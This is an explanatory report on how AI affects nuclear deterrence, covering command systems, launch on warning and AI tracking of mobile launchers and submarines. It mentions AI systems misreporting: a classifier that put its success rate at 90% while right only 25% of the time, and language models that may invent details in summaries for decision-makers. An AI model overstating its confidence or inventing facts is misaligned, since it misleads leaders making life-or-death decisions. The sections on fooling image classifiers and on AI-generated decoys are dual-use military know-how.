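# AI, the tracking of nuclear forces, and AI in nuclear command systems

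## What are second strikes, counterforce and nuclear command systems?

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Nine states have such weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. For deterrence to work, enough weapons must survive an attack to strike back, and leaders must be able to tell a real attack from a false alarm. Artificial intelligence (AI) affects both conditions, because it may help one state find another's hidden missiles, and because states are adding it to the systems that warn leaders of an attack, advise them and transmit their orders.

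### Retaliation and survival

A second strike is nuclear retaliation by a state that has already suffered a nuclear attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, called it the cornerstone of deterrence on the podcast 80,000 Hours, because striking first would be suicidal as long as each side could still do unacceptable damage after absorbing an attack. Her co-author Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, added that this limits what even a much stronger state can demand. By his estimate the US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet US leaders cannot push Russia far on matters its leaders regard as vital, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear war.

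A second strike requires survivability, the likelihood that enough of a nuclear force would survive an attack to retaliate. A large arsenal can still have low survivability. If a state kept 1,000 warheads in three depots known to its enemy, a surprise attack on those depots could destroy them all. The United Kingdom has only about 225 warheads, but Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, that it keeps about 40 of them on a submarine at sea at any given time. An enemy that cannot find that submarine cannot prevent retaliation, even with a much larger arsenal.

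The number of weapons a state has still affects whether its forces can survive an attack. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press name three ways states protect their forces: hardening, concealment and redundancy. Redundancy means having so many weapons, of enough different kinds, that no single attack could destroy them all. It matters most when an enemy can find a state's weapons or break through their protection.

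### How each kind of force survives

A silo is a reinforced shaft in the ground that holds one missile. It is hardened, so a warhead has to land very close to destroy the missile inside. But a silo cannot move, and its location is known. The United States keeps all 400 of its land-based intercontinental missiles in silos, with one warhead on each, so an attacker must use at least one warhead for every warhead it destroys. Russia divides its 324 land-based intercontinental missiles between silos and vehicles. China has about 320 silos for one type of missile, and the Pentagon says more than 100 of them are loaded. An attacker who cannot tell which silos are empty would have to hit them all.

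A mobile launcher is a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile. It has little armour against a nuclear blast, so it depends on moving and on hiding under netting or bridges or in tunnels. Russia and China rely on mobile launchers, and North Korea, India and Pakistan use them for most of their land-based missiles. The United States has none, and Winter-Levy said on 80,000 Hours that this is because Americans would not put up with nuclear missiles on their roads.

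Missile submarines (SSBNs) are nuclear-powered submarines that carry nuclear ballistic missiles. Water hides them because radar barely penetrates it, and most analysts regard them as the most survivable nuclear force. The United States has 14, which carry more than half of its deployed strategic (long-range) warheads. Russia has 13, China six, France and the United Kingdom four each, and India three in service. The United Kingdom relies on them alone. These counts somewhat overstate the survivable force, since only submarines at sea are hidden and those in port are easy targets.

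Bombers are the most exposed of the four while they are on a runway. They survive by spreading out over many airfields and taking off quickly on warning. During the Cold War, the United States also kept some of them armed and in the air. Ukrainian drones damaged several of Russia's strategic bombers in 2025, and Russia dispersed many of the rest to other bases. But a leader can call bombers back after sending them off, which isn't possible with ballistic missiles.

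The following estimates, from Kristensen and Korda, are for January 2026. "Deployed" warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

| State | Usable warheads | Deployed | Main forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | Silos, mobile launchers, submarines, bombers |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | Silos, submarines, bombers |
| China | 620 | 34 | Silos, mobile launchers, submarines, bombers |
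| France | 290 | 280 | Submarines, aircraft |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | Submarines |
| India | 190 | 12 | Land-based missiles, aircraft, submarines |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | Land-based missiles, aircraft |
| Israel | 90 | 0 | Land-based missiles, aircraft, possibly submarines |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 | Land-based missiles |
| Total | 9,745 | 4,012 | |

Retired warheads awaiting dismantlement bring the world total to about 12,187. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads sit on ballistic missiles at high alert, and nearly all of those are Russian or American. China and Pakistan store most or all of their warheads separately from their missiles. That lowers the danger of an accidental launch, but in a crisis crews would have to bring the warheads out and fit them, and an enemy might see them doing it.

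All of these figures are uncertain, and governments are disclosing less. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) notes that the United Kingdom stopped publishing numbers for its operational forces in 2021 and that France announced a similar decision in early 2026.

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each of them 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the world's two largest nuclear arsenals without binding caps for the first time in more than half a century. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump ignored the offer and asked for a treaty that would include China, which China refused.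 The treaty's inspections had already stopped in 2020, during the pandemic, and never resumed. On 19 November 2026 the three countries announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their joint statement contained no steps towards limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

### Counterforce and the disarming first strike

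Counterforce means targeting an opponent's weapons and command systems instead of its cities. Its most ambitious form is the disarming first strike, an attack meant to destroy so much of an opponent's nuclear force that the opponent cannot retaliate effectively. Some strategists call this a "splendid" first strike.

Counterforce can also have a more modest aim, which strategists call damage limitation. A state that believes nuclear war has begun, or that it cannot avoid one, might attack the enemy's weapons so that fewer of them land on its own territory. If the enemy has 100 missiles and the attack destroys 90, it has limited the damage a great deal, since ten missiles would kill far fewer people than a hundred. But it has failed as a disarming strike, because the enemy could still fire ten nuclear missiles at cities, a catastrophe that hardly any political gain could justify.

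A disarming strike requires the attacker to find nearly every weapon at about the same time, whereas damage limitation benefits from each additional weapon found. AI that improves tracking could therefore help war planners limit damage long before it made a disarming strike possible. The other country cannot easily tell which purpose the planners have, because the same sensors and missiles serve both.

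Lieber and Press think counterforce has real value for the United States because it could discourage adversaries from starting or escalating a conventional war, and could protect the US population if deterrence failed. They also accept that it may set off arms races and push opponents to deploy their weapons in dangerous ways. Their case rests on a judgement that more accurate missiles are making hardening less effective and better sensors are making concealment less effective.

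An attacker can defeat a second strike by destroying the other side's weapons. On 80,000 Hours, Lalwani listed two other ways, which are building missile defences strong enough to stop the weapons that survive and attacking the networks through which leaders make nuclear decisions and pass them on. Attacking the networks could work because a submarine that never receives an order may pose no threat.

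### From warning to launch

Those networks are called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. They include the people and machines that detect an attack, inform leaders and relay their orders. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count more than 250 components in the American system, including satellites, radars, telephone lines and airborne command posts. Successive governments added these components over decades without an overall design.

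The nuclear command system is governed by a rule known as "always/never". Crews must always be able to carry out a president's order to launch, in any conditions, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without that order. These requirements conflict because measures that make an ordered launch more certain, such as giving more people launch authority or removing a check, tend to make a mistaken launch more likely.

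The US system is the best documented, and it would handle a missile attack roughly as follows. A land-based missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive. Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat from its motors, which burn for the first few minutes. Once the motors stop, the satellites can no longer detect the missile, and large ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom take over as it rises into their view. These satellites and radars, and the computers that process their data, make up the early warning system.

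Besides tracking missiles, the radars help confirm that an attack is real. The United States and Russia treat an attack as genuine only after two independent kinds of sensor have detected it, a rule called dual phenomenology. Heat from a fire might trigger a false alarm from an infrared satellite, but it would not produce a matching radar track. The rule delays confirmation, because a radar cannot detect a missile until it has climbed above the radar's horizon.

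Officers at the warning and command centres then have to judge whether the reports show an attack, a test, a space launch or a fault. If they cannot rule out an attack, the president joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defense and military advisers. The president alone can authorise the use of US nuclear weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains. Advisers may give their views, but the president does not need their agreement, and they must transmit the order once the president gives it.

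The order goes out as an Emergency Action Message, a coded instruction to the crews in missile control centres, bombers and submarines. If an attack has wrecked the command centres on the ground, airborne command posts can send it instead. The crews check that the message is authentic, then launch. Land-based missiles can reportedly be launched within about five minutes of the president's decision, and submarine missiles within about 15.

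Submarines can leave the side under attack much less time for the whole sequence. A missile fired from a submarine near the US coast might arrive in about 15 minutes, half the time a land-based one takes.

### Launch on warning

A leader who receives such a report can wait for the attack to land and retaliate with whatever survives, which strategists call riding out the attack. The alternative is launch on warning, which means retaliating after sensors report an attack but before its warheads land.

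If leaders expect an attack to destroy their missiles, they will be strongly tempted to fire them first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Separating the hype from reality* describes this pressure as "use it or lose it". It applies mainly to missiles in silos. Submarines at sea do not create it, because the incoming warheads do not threaten them.

Launch on warning requires a country to launch its missiles before the incoming ones arrive, a deadline that a leader prepared to ride out the attack does not face. Detection, assessment, the conference, the transmission of the order and the launch itself must all happen during the incoming missiles' flight, and the leader has only the remaining time to decide. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) cites an estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options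 and decide. Bruce Blair, a Princeton researcher and former missile launch officer, gave The Japan Times (2017) about the same figure for an attack by 100 Russian missiles in the middle of the night.

The danger is that the warning may be wrong, as several have been, and that no one can recall a ballistic missile. Critics quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations think miscalculation is most likely when one person has only a few minutes to decide. Defenders of current US policy reply that nothing obliges a president to launch on warning, and that US forces can absorb a first attack and still respond. That is correct, but if the submarines are enough to deter an attack by themselves, the option of firing the silo missiles early adds little and carries most of the risk. The stronger argument for keeping the option is that an attacker has less reason to strike the silo missiles if it cannot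 count on destroying them before they launch.

China appears to be moving towards the same posture. The Pentagon assesses that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes, with ground radars to confirm it. Kristensen and Korda note that China still affirms its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

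### Which kinds of AI

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) notes that automation and AI have been part of nuclear operations for decades. In the late 1950s, one of the first computer networks linked US air-defence radars to the centres that directed interceptors. The word "AI" now covers programs that work and fail in different ways.

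Rule-based automation follows instructions that people wrote in advance. For example, a program sounds an alert if a source stays above a set brightness for a set number of seconds. Engineers can read the rule, test it and know what it will do with a given input. The rule fails when something happens that its writers did not foresee, such as an unusual reflection of sunlight.

A classifier is a program trained on examples to identify what an image or signal contains. It might label a heat source as a missile, a forest fire or a reflection, with a score for each. Classifiers can handle variety that no one could write down as rules, so they are also well suited to finding mobile launchers in satellite pictures. But their scores are reliable only when the input resembles the training examples, and no one has recordings of a real nuclear missile attack to train them on.

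A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that answers questions, summarises and recommends. In a nuclear command system, it might condense sensor reports and the latest intelligence into a paragraph for the emergency conference. This is a form of decision support, which is software that summarises information or proposes options but does not give the order. A language model can invent a detail or leave out a doubt and still produce a paragraph that reads as smoothly as a correct one, so a tired official with eight minutes left would struggle to notice the error.

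A software agent is usually a language model connected to other programs so it can take a series of actions towards a goal. It might point a second satellite at a missile field, search a database of past launches and send its findings to a command centre. A person can in principle catch an error made by a classifier or a language model before anything happens, but an agent may already have acted on its error by moving a satellite away from where it was needed or sending an alarm that other systems treat as independent confirmation.

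Where a program sits in the chain matters as much as what type it is. A simple rule with the power to launch missiles would be far more dangerous than an advanced language model that schedules repairs. Kristensen and Korda report a general assumption that AI so far does mostly less dangerous work, in maintenance, training and routine monitoring, although the secrecy around NC3 makes this hard to confirm from outside.

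## Can AI find and follow mobile missile launchers?

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker must search a large area for vehicles that might be launchers, recognise which of them are, follow each one as it moves, and hit it before it gets away. If any of these steps fails, the launcher survives. AI has improved recognition the most and helps somewhat with searching and following. It does little for the strike, which depends on how fast missiles fly and whether they can change course.

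The US military has worked on the problem for years. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) describes Project Maven, which began in 2017 and used AI to pick out targets in drone video from Iraq and Syria, and a research effort to spot North Korean launch preparations in satellite images. The strategist Paul Bracken argued in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) that such technology makes the United States and others increasingly able to attack mobile nuclear forces. A more sceptical study, *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), points out that an attacker would have to find and follow all of a country's launchers, which is much harder than following one.

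### What each sensor sees

Four kinds of sensor matter most. The satellite figures in this table come from Fetter and Sankaran and describe the position in 2024.

| Sensor | What it detects | How often it can look | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical satellites | Shape and markings, in fine detail | 21 SkySat satellites: about six times a day. More than 150 smaller Dove satellites: once a day, in less detail | Night, cloud, camouflage |
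| Radar satellites | Large metal objects, by day or night and through cloud | Depends on the number in orbit; the company ICEYE had launched 18 | Jamming, radar-absorbing covers, decoys |
| Signals satellites | The position of a radio transmitter | Only while the launcher is transmitting | Radio silence, landlines, very short transmissions, fake transmitters |
| Drones and aircraft | Moving and parked vehicles, by camera or radar | Without a break for hours | Air defences, and closed airspace in peacetime |

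Optical satellites give the clearest pictures but need daylight and clear sky, which coincide for only about 30% of all hours over land. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather at two US submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that a satellite could have seen all four at once less than 1% of the time. Detail is also limited. The Dove satellites can distinguish objects about four metres across, so a 20-metre launcher would appear as a blur about five pixels long.

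Synthetic-aperture radar fills many of these gaps. The satellite sends out pulses as it moves and combines the echoes as if one very large antenna had received them, which produces a detailed image of the ground. Another radar mode detects moving vehicles, whose echoes return at a slightly different frequency from those off the ground around them. This is difficult from orbit because the satellite's own speed shifts the frequency of every echo far more than a truck's speed does, but a Canadian satellite launched in the 2000s could detect cars moving at just 8 km/h. A launcher that stops disappears from the movement mode but can still appear in a radar image.

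Software can use one of these sensors to direct another. A signals satellite might pick up a transmission and narrow the search to one valley. A radar satellite then images the valley through cloud, a classifier marks three long vehicles, and an optical satellite photographs them when the sky clears. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence* describes radar and optical satellites being used together in this way to find ships that have switched off their tracking beacons. Ships are easier to find, though, because a steel hull stands out against open water, while a launcher on a motorway is one heavy vehicle among thousands.

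The software must also decide which sightings are of the same vehicle. If ten trucks drive into a wood and ten drive out an hour later, there are more than 3.6 million ways to match them up, and each further set of sightings multiplies the possibilities. The software therefore has to use approximations, which sometimes give the wrong answer. *Military Deception* (2019), by Geist and Blumenthal of the RAND Corporation, says that these programs match sightings fairly well when there is little clutter but get worse quickly when there is more.

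### A million vehicles and 100 launchers

Suppose a country has a million vehicles, 100 of which are missile launchers. A classifier examines an image of each vehicle, correctly flagging 99% of the launchers and wrongly flagging 0.1% of the other vehicles. It therefore flags 99 launchers and about 1,000 other vehicles, so only about one flag in 11 is correct. Most flags are wrong despite the classifier's accuracy because ordinary vehicles outnumber launchers by about 10,000 to one.

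Fetter and Sankaran give a more pessimistic estimate. If there were a million other vehicles for each launcher, they estimate, a classifier with an error rate of only 0.01% could produce about 100 false targets for every true one.

A second look can remove most of the false alarms. If another sensor had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, checking the roughly 1,100 flagged vehicles would leave 98 launchers and one false target. But the mistakes are often not independent. A fuel tanker that resembles a launcher in a photograph may also resemble one on radar, and a well-made decoy is meant to fool both. The second look also takes time. Ten analysts dividing the flagged vehicles among them and spending one minute on each would need nearly two hours, and by then many of the launchers could have moved.

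Published tests show that classifiers can greatly speed up a search for fixed targets. In 2017 researchers at the University of Missouri trained one to find Chinese surface-to-air missile sites across about 90,000 square km. Analysts using it finished the search in 42 minutes, compared with about 60 hours by eye, with similar accuracy of around 90%. But those sites are fixed and have a distinctive layout that is visible from space. *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020) presents a classifier that was at least 95% accurate on mobile targets, mainly aircraft and construction vehicles, but no one was trying to hide them.

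A US Air Force experiment, which Fetter and Sankaran recount, went much worse. The Air Force trained a program to recognise a surface-to-surface missile seen from a slanting angle, and it did well at this. When shown several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right only 25% of the time, but it still estimated its success rate at 90%. The false confidence is more dangerous than the low accuracy. Commanders could plan around a program they knew was usually wrong, but false confidence could lead them to believe they had found launchers when they had not.

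These results are several years old, and classifiers have improved a great deal since. More training images, including simulated ones from many angles, should fix the fault in the Air Force program. It is harder to prepare for tricks that an enemy saves for wartime. If a country never uses its best camouflage in peacetime exercises, no one can train a classifier on that camouflage or measure how well the classifier would work against it.

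### How far a launcher can get

Finding a launcher is of little use if the attacker then loses it. Suppose a launcher drives out of view and can travel at 40 km/h. After 30 minutes it could be up to 20 km away in any direction. On open ground, the area in which it might be is a circle with a radius of 20 km:

π × 20² ≈ 1,260 square km

The search area grows with the square of the time, from about 35 square km after five minutes to about 5,000 after an hour. It is considerably smaller if the launcher has to stay on roads. On a single road with no turnings, the launcher must be somewhere along a 40 km stretch after an hour, and satellites can check that far more quickly than a whole circle. Every junction adds more road to search, and if the launcher can leave the road, much of the open ground has to be searched too.

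This is why the time between satellite passes matters. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Lieber and Press presume that passes 24 minutes apart, together with drones and other aircraft, could give real-time tracking. But in 24 minutes a launcher moving at 40 km/h can travel 16 km, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 800 square km. A model grant proposal from 2021, the Stanton Foundation's *Stage 1 Example*, makes the same criticism of the wider debate: regular gaps of tens of minutes would repeatedly let launchers move tens of kilometres unseen.

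AI can narrow the search area by learning where launchers usually go. If a unit has used the same six clearings in every exercise, a program would rank those clearings as the first places to search. This would help find crews with fixed habits, but crews can change their habits and have a strong reason to do so in a crisis.

The same calculation applies after the attacker fires, because a launcher in plain view at the start of a missile's half-hour flight may be many kilometres away by the end. The attacker could try sending new coordinates to missiles in flight, but the United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive them, because an enemy might interfere with the signal or divert the warhead. Existing warheads also cannot manoeuvre after they separate from the missile, about ten minutes into the flight.

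An attacker could instead cover the whole area where the launcher could be with nuclear explosions. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take between several and a dozen warheads for each launcher confined to a single road, and at least several dozen for a launcher that can use many roads or drive off them. Shorter gaps between observations and faster missiles would reduce these numbers, but better recognition would not.

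### The price of constant watch

Closing the gaps would require many more radar satellites. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office, which analyses spending for the US Congress, examined a design with 21 large satellites. It would have cost $33–46 billion to develop and build, and about as much again to run for 20 years, but could have imaged a given place only 20–40% of the time. Imaging it 75% of the time would have taken 88 satellites, with each additional one costing roughly $1 billion. Congress had already cancelled an earlier programme over similar concerns.

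In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), Li, an arms-control specialist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, doubted that the proposed American radar satellites could persistently follow China's DF-31 launchers. But Li also thought the launchers were not guaranteed to survive, because the United States had so many warheads to use against them.

The most detailed test of the idea is *Hide and Seek*, Thomas MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. MacDonald designed several sets of radar satellites and ran repeated simulations with random variations to see how often they would detect launchers. The thesis also modelled how the attacker's uncertainty about each launcher's location would grow, and how many warheads it would take to cover the resulting area. It considered two defending countries, one with forces comparable to the attacker's and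 one weaker. Tracking needed at least 50 satellites, costing a few hundred billion dollars in total. The satellites were also vulnerable to countermeasures that were cheap or that the defending country already had. MacDonald concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to undermine the survivability of mobile missiles.

Cost may not remain an obstacle to tracking launchers with radar satellites for much longer. ICEYE's satellites weigh 85 kg and cost $5–10 million each. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that small radars like these each survey about a hundredth of the area that one of the large satellites in the 2007 study would have covered. On that basis, about 2,100 of them would match the fleet of 21, for $10–21 billion. The comparison is rough because it leaves out launch and operating costs, and a small radar may not be able to follow a slow truck. But a country with thousands of communication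 satellites already in orbit could plausibly build such a fleet. MacDonald's conclusion therefore depends more on the countermeasures than on the cost.

### Hiding and deceiving

Many countermeasures are simple. Crews can park under netting that blocks the view from above and scatters or absorbs radar. They can put out decoys with the shape and metal content of a real launcher, so that the attacker wastes time and warheads. They can also wait in tunnels, where no satellite can see them. An attacker can watch the tunnel entrances and bomb them, but if a tunnel has several exits, the attacker has to watch them all. If a launcher comes out at night under cloud, radar might be the only sensor that can detect it.

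A country can also disguise a launcher as an ordinary vehicle. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a small intercontinental missile that would travel in a vehicle that looked like a common articulated lorry and weighed about the same. Even with the sharpest satellite images, an analyst could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of other lorries on Soviet roads. This is cheaper than building decoys because the country's normal traffic already provides them.

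The defending country might also attack the satellites. Russia and China have been developing anti-satellite weapons, which would be effective against a few large satellites. A fleet of hundreds would be much harder to disable, and its owner could launch replacements. Jamming is easier because it only has to block the radar's view of one region while the launchers move.

When RAND held three workshops in 2017, experts were already divided over how AI would affect this contest. Geist and Lohn (2018) report in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* that one group, mostly nuclear-security specialists, concluded that AI could track and target another state's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent AI researcher, disagreed. They thought that most machine-learning systems were inherently vulnerable to being fooled, so states could exploit this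 weakness to hide their launchers. At a later workshop, policy officials suggested attacking the sensors and communications that the AI depended on instead of the AI itself.

Research on image classifiers partly supports the doubters. Changes to an image that are too slight for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel it. A change designed to fool one classifier often fools others, so an enemy may not need a copy of the classifier it wants to fool. In 2020 researchers broke 13 proposed defences against such attacks, but they found no single attack that worked against all of them. A pattern that works in a computer file may also fail when it is painted on a launcher and seen from orbit through haze.

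Edward Geist has since gone further, arguing that AI helps deceivers at least as much as seekers. Geist and Blumenthal pointed to a method, best known for producing lifelike pictures of people who do not exist, in which one program makes fakes and another tries to detect them, so that both improve. A military could use it to generate false radar images or radio traffic, and to plan where to put real and fake launchers so that the whole picture made no sense. Geist and Blumenthal call such a system a "fog of war machine". They think the hider has the better data, because a military knows everything about its own launchers while the seeker must learn from partial and possibly faked observations.

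Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) also argues against the idea that more data will eventually reveal everything. According to Lin's review of the book, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), Geist gives two reasons. First, some data will be false, and deciding which to distrust requires a judgement that the data cannot supply. Second, as sensors multiply, the computing needed to work out what is there can grow faster than computers improve.

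The point about false data is stronger than the one about computing limits. Lin accepts that those limits apply to the worst cases and that ordinary cases may be manageable, especially if an approximate answer is good enough. The searching side also needs to find only perhaps a hundred vehicles, not understand a whole battlefield. But more computing cannot distinguish a real launcher from a decoy if every sensor receives the same signal from both.

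Geist's argument has a weakness too. The hider does not know exactly what the other side's sensors and classifiers can detect, because those capabilities are secret, so it may believe its decoys are working when the enemy has already identified them. Good deception also takes constant discipline, since one careless radio call or one launcher driving out of a supposedly empty shed can reveal a site. Neither side can fully test its methods before a war, but that uncertainty favours the hider, because an attacker who planned to disarm a nuclear state would need to be confident of finding nearly all of its weapons.

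### The Scud hunt and the wars with Iran

The best-known hunt for mobile launchers took place in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq fired about 90 Scud ballistic missiles, mainly at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The US-led coalition controlled the air and carried out roughly 1,500 strikes against launchers, hiding places and other missile targets. Iraqi crews hid under bridges, used decoys, and drove off within minutes of firing. Pilots spotted a launch or a launcher about 40 times, but they could locate the target well enough to release weapons only eight times. The US Air Force's own postwar survey found no firm proof that aircraft had destroyed any mobile launcher. The hunt may still have helped, since Iraq fired less often as the war went on.

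The rest of that war went so well for the coalition that some commanders expected the problem to disappear. Lin quotes the head of the US Air Force, who predicted in 1996 that within the first quarter of the 21st century it would be possible to find and target anything that moved on the earth's surface. The wars with Iran came at the end of that period.

In June 2025 Israel fought a 12-day war with Iran and won control of much of Iranian airspace, which let its aircraft and drones search for launchers directly. The Israeli military said it had destroyed or disabled about 200 of them, roughly half the total. That was far better than the coalition's record in 1991, but Iran was still firing missiles on the last morning of the war.

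The war that the United States and Israel began in February 2026 was much larger. Manson (2026), in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, reports that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven, by then a full targeting platform, drew on more than 150 data sources and included Anthropic's language model Claude. US Central Command told Manson that AI did the first screening of incoming data, freeing analysts to check and interpret it. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the total at 13,000 targets after a month.

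The public evidence does not show how much AI contributed to finding launchers. The closest thing to an official statement came from Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command. He said that AI tools were helping to destroy Iranian missiles, drones and ships, and that people always made the final decision to fire, according to Sky News Arabia's *American official: this is how the army uses AI against Iran*. But AI could help to destroy missiles by sorting intelligence, choosing weapons or assessing damage, without finding any launchers. Mint's *How AI is turbocharging the war in Iran* reports that the United States and Israel have declined to say exactly how they use AI.

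It is clearer that many of Iran's weapons survived. The Spokesman-Review's *Iran has limited the impact of US strikes, intelligence says* reports Western intelligence assessments that Iran spread its launchers around the country and moved them between sites. i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes* summarises US assessments that many of the places the United States hit probably held dummies, and that crews brought some underground launchers back into use within hours. In November, Ben Ari (2026), in ynet's *The intelligence assessment that contradicts the declarations of "destruction"*, relayed a US estimate that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, at least half its pre-war stock. That estimate covers missiles rather than launchers, and some of the missiles may be new. But the wide range shows how uncertain the count remained even after a long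 air campaign, and officials admitted in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* that the exact number was difficult to track.

### Why Russia and China are different

In most respects, Iran was an easier target than Russia or China would be. Its attackers could fly over much of the country, so they could use drones and aircraft as well as satellites. Russia and China have far stronger air defences and are much larger: Russia is about ten times the size of Iran, and China about six times. The attackers in Iran also had weeks to learn from their mistakes and hit the same site again, while a disarming first strike would have to work on the first attempt.

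Other differences could make Russian or Chinese launchers easier to destroy than Iran's. The strikes on Iran used conventional weapons, which have to land on or very near a launcher, whereas a nuclear warhead could destroy one from some distance away. An intercontinental missile also needs a larger vehicle than most of Iran's missiles do, and a larger vehicle is harder to disguise or hide in a small building. The survival of Iran's launchers therefore does not prove that Russian or Chinese ones would survive a nuclear attack.

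North Korea is more exposed than either. Its territory is less than a tenth the size of Iran's, its air defences are old, and it has no submarine force at sea as a backup. Fetter and Sankaran think Russia or China might help it to fool American classifiers. Without such help, its mobile launchers are more threatened by better tracking than those of any other nuclear state.

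## Can AI find missile submarines at sea?

A missile submarine on patrol is much harder to find than a mobile launcher because seawater blocks most of the signals that satellites and aircraft rely on. Navies mainly listen for submarines, and AI can help them detect fainter sounds. Most published studies predict a modest gain, though some analysts think large networks of satellites and drones could eventually expose submarines.

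### Why navies listen

Salt makes seawater conduct electricity. A radio wave that enters it sets up electric currents, which use up the wave's energy. Higher-frequency waves die out sooner, and those from an imaging radar fade within a few millimetres. Navies send orders to submarines at much lower frequencies, around 20 kilohertz, but even these waves lose almost two-thirds of their strength every two metres or so, so a submarine has to come fairly close to the surface to receive them. Blue-green light travels further, perhaps a couple of hundred metres in clear water, and low-frequency sound can travel hundreds of kilometres.

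Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo. In Scientific American, Bob Headrick of the US Office of Naval Research compared this to switching on a flashlight, because it gives the searcher information but also reveals where the searcher is. Passive sonar only listens, so a submarine can use it without revealing its position.

A passive sonar has many underwater microphones, called hydrophones, in a long line. Sound from a given direction reaches each hydrophone at a slightly different time. A computer shifts the recordings so that sounds from that direction line up, then adds them together. This makes the sound of a submarine in that direction louder, while noise from elsewhere partly cancels out. The computer also splits the sound by frequency, because pumps and turbines hum at steady pitches, unlike waves and rain. An operator or a software classifier then judges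 whether the sound comes from a submarine, a cargo ship or a whale. The result is usually a direction without a distance, so to locate the submarine, the listener must move and take more readings or combine them with another sensor's.

### The passive sonar equation

Engineers estimate whether a sonar will detect a submarine with this equation:

SE = SL − TL − NL + AG − DT

Every term is in decibels, a scale on which 6 more means about four times the power.

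- **SL, source level:** how loud the submarine is, as if measured one metre away.
- **TL, transmission loss:** how much the sound weakens on its way to the sonar.
- **NL, noise level:** how loud the sea is at the sonar, from ships, waves and animals.
- **AG, array gain:** how much the line of hydrophones improves the signal relative to the noise.
- **DT, detection threshold:** how far the signal must stand out from the noise before the system reports a submarine, given how many false alarms its users will accept.
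- **SE, signal excess:** what remains. The sonar is likely to detect the submarine if this is above zero.

Take a submarine with a source level of 120 decibels in a sea with a noise level of 70, and a sonar with an array gain of 15 and a threshold of 5. The signal excess reaches zero when the transmission loss is 60 decibels. If the sound spreads out evenly in all directions, which engineers call spherical spreading, the loss at a distance of r metres is:

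TL = 20 log₁₀(r)

A loss of 60 decibels corresponds to a range of 1,000 metres. If better software lowers the detection threshold by 6 decibels, the sonar can tolerate a loss of 66 decibels, which doubles the range to about 2,000 metres. But if the other navy makes its submarine 6 decibels quieter, the source level falls to 114 decibels and the range returns to 1,000 metres. Sound trapped between the surface and a shallow seabed can weaken more slowly with distance, in which case 6 decibels would add more range, but the quieter submarine would still cancel the gain.

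AI mainly affects the detection threshold, and it may also improve the array gain. It can't make the submarine louder or the sea quieter. To be useful, it has to separate submarines from noise more accurately. Simply setting the software to report fainter sounds doesn't help, because a sonar searching a large area makes thousands or millions of decisions an hour. As in the search for launchers, even a low error rate would overwhelm its operators with false alarms.

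Sea conditions can change the result by far more than 6 decibels. In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) cites measurements near China's Hainan Island in which transmission loss changed by 20 to 30 decibels with small changes in direction. Under spherical spreading, 20 decibels is a tenfold difference in range. Noise in the Barents Sea, where Russian missile submarines patrol, has recently been rising by about 10 decibels a decade as shipping increases. Simulations in *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) suggest that warmer seas will also shorten detection ranges in most areas.

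In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (*International Security*, 2026), the most recent major study of the subject, Sanchez examines quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics and finds that only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection. Sanchez calls the improvement evolutionary and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. The Australian, British and US navies are nonetheless interested in using AI on sensor data to hunt Chinese submarines, according to Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea*.

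The sonar equation makes Sanchez's conclusion plausible, but a navy could install new sonar software on its whole fleet within months, whereas making submarines quieter may require a long refit or a new class of submarine. Stefanick also thinks the quietest submarines are approaching the point where further quieting brings little benefit. The advantage from better software could therefore last for years. But it might only mean detecting a very quiet submarine at two kilometres instead of one, in an ocean thousands of kilometres wide.

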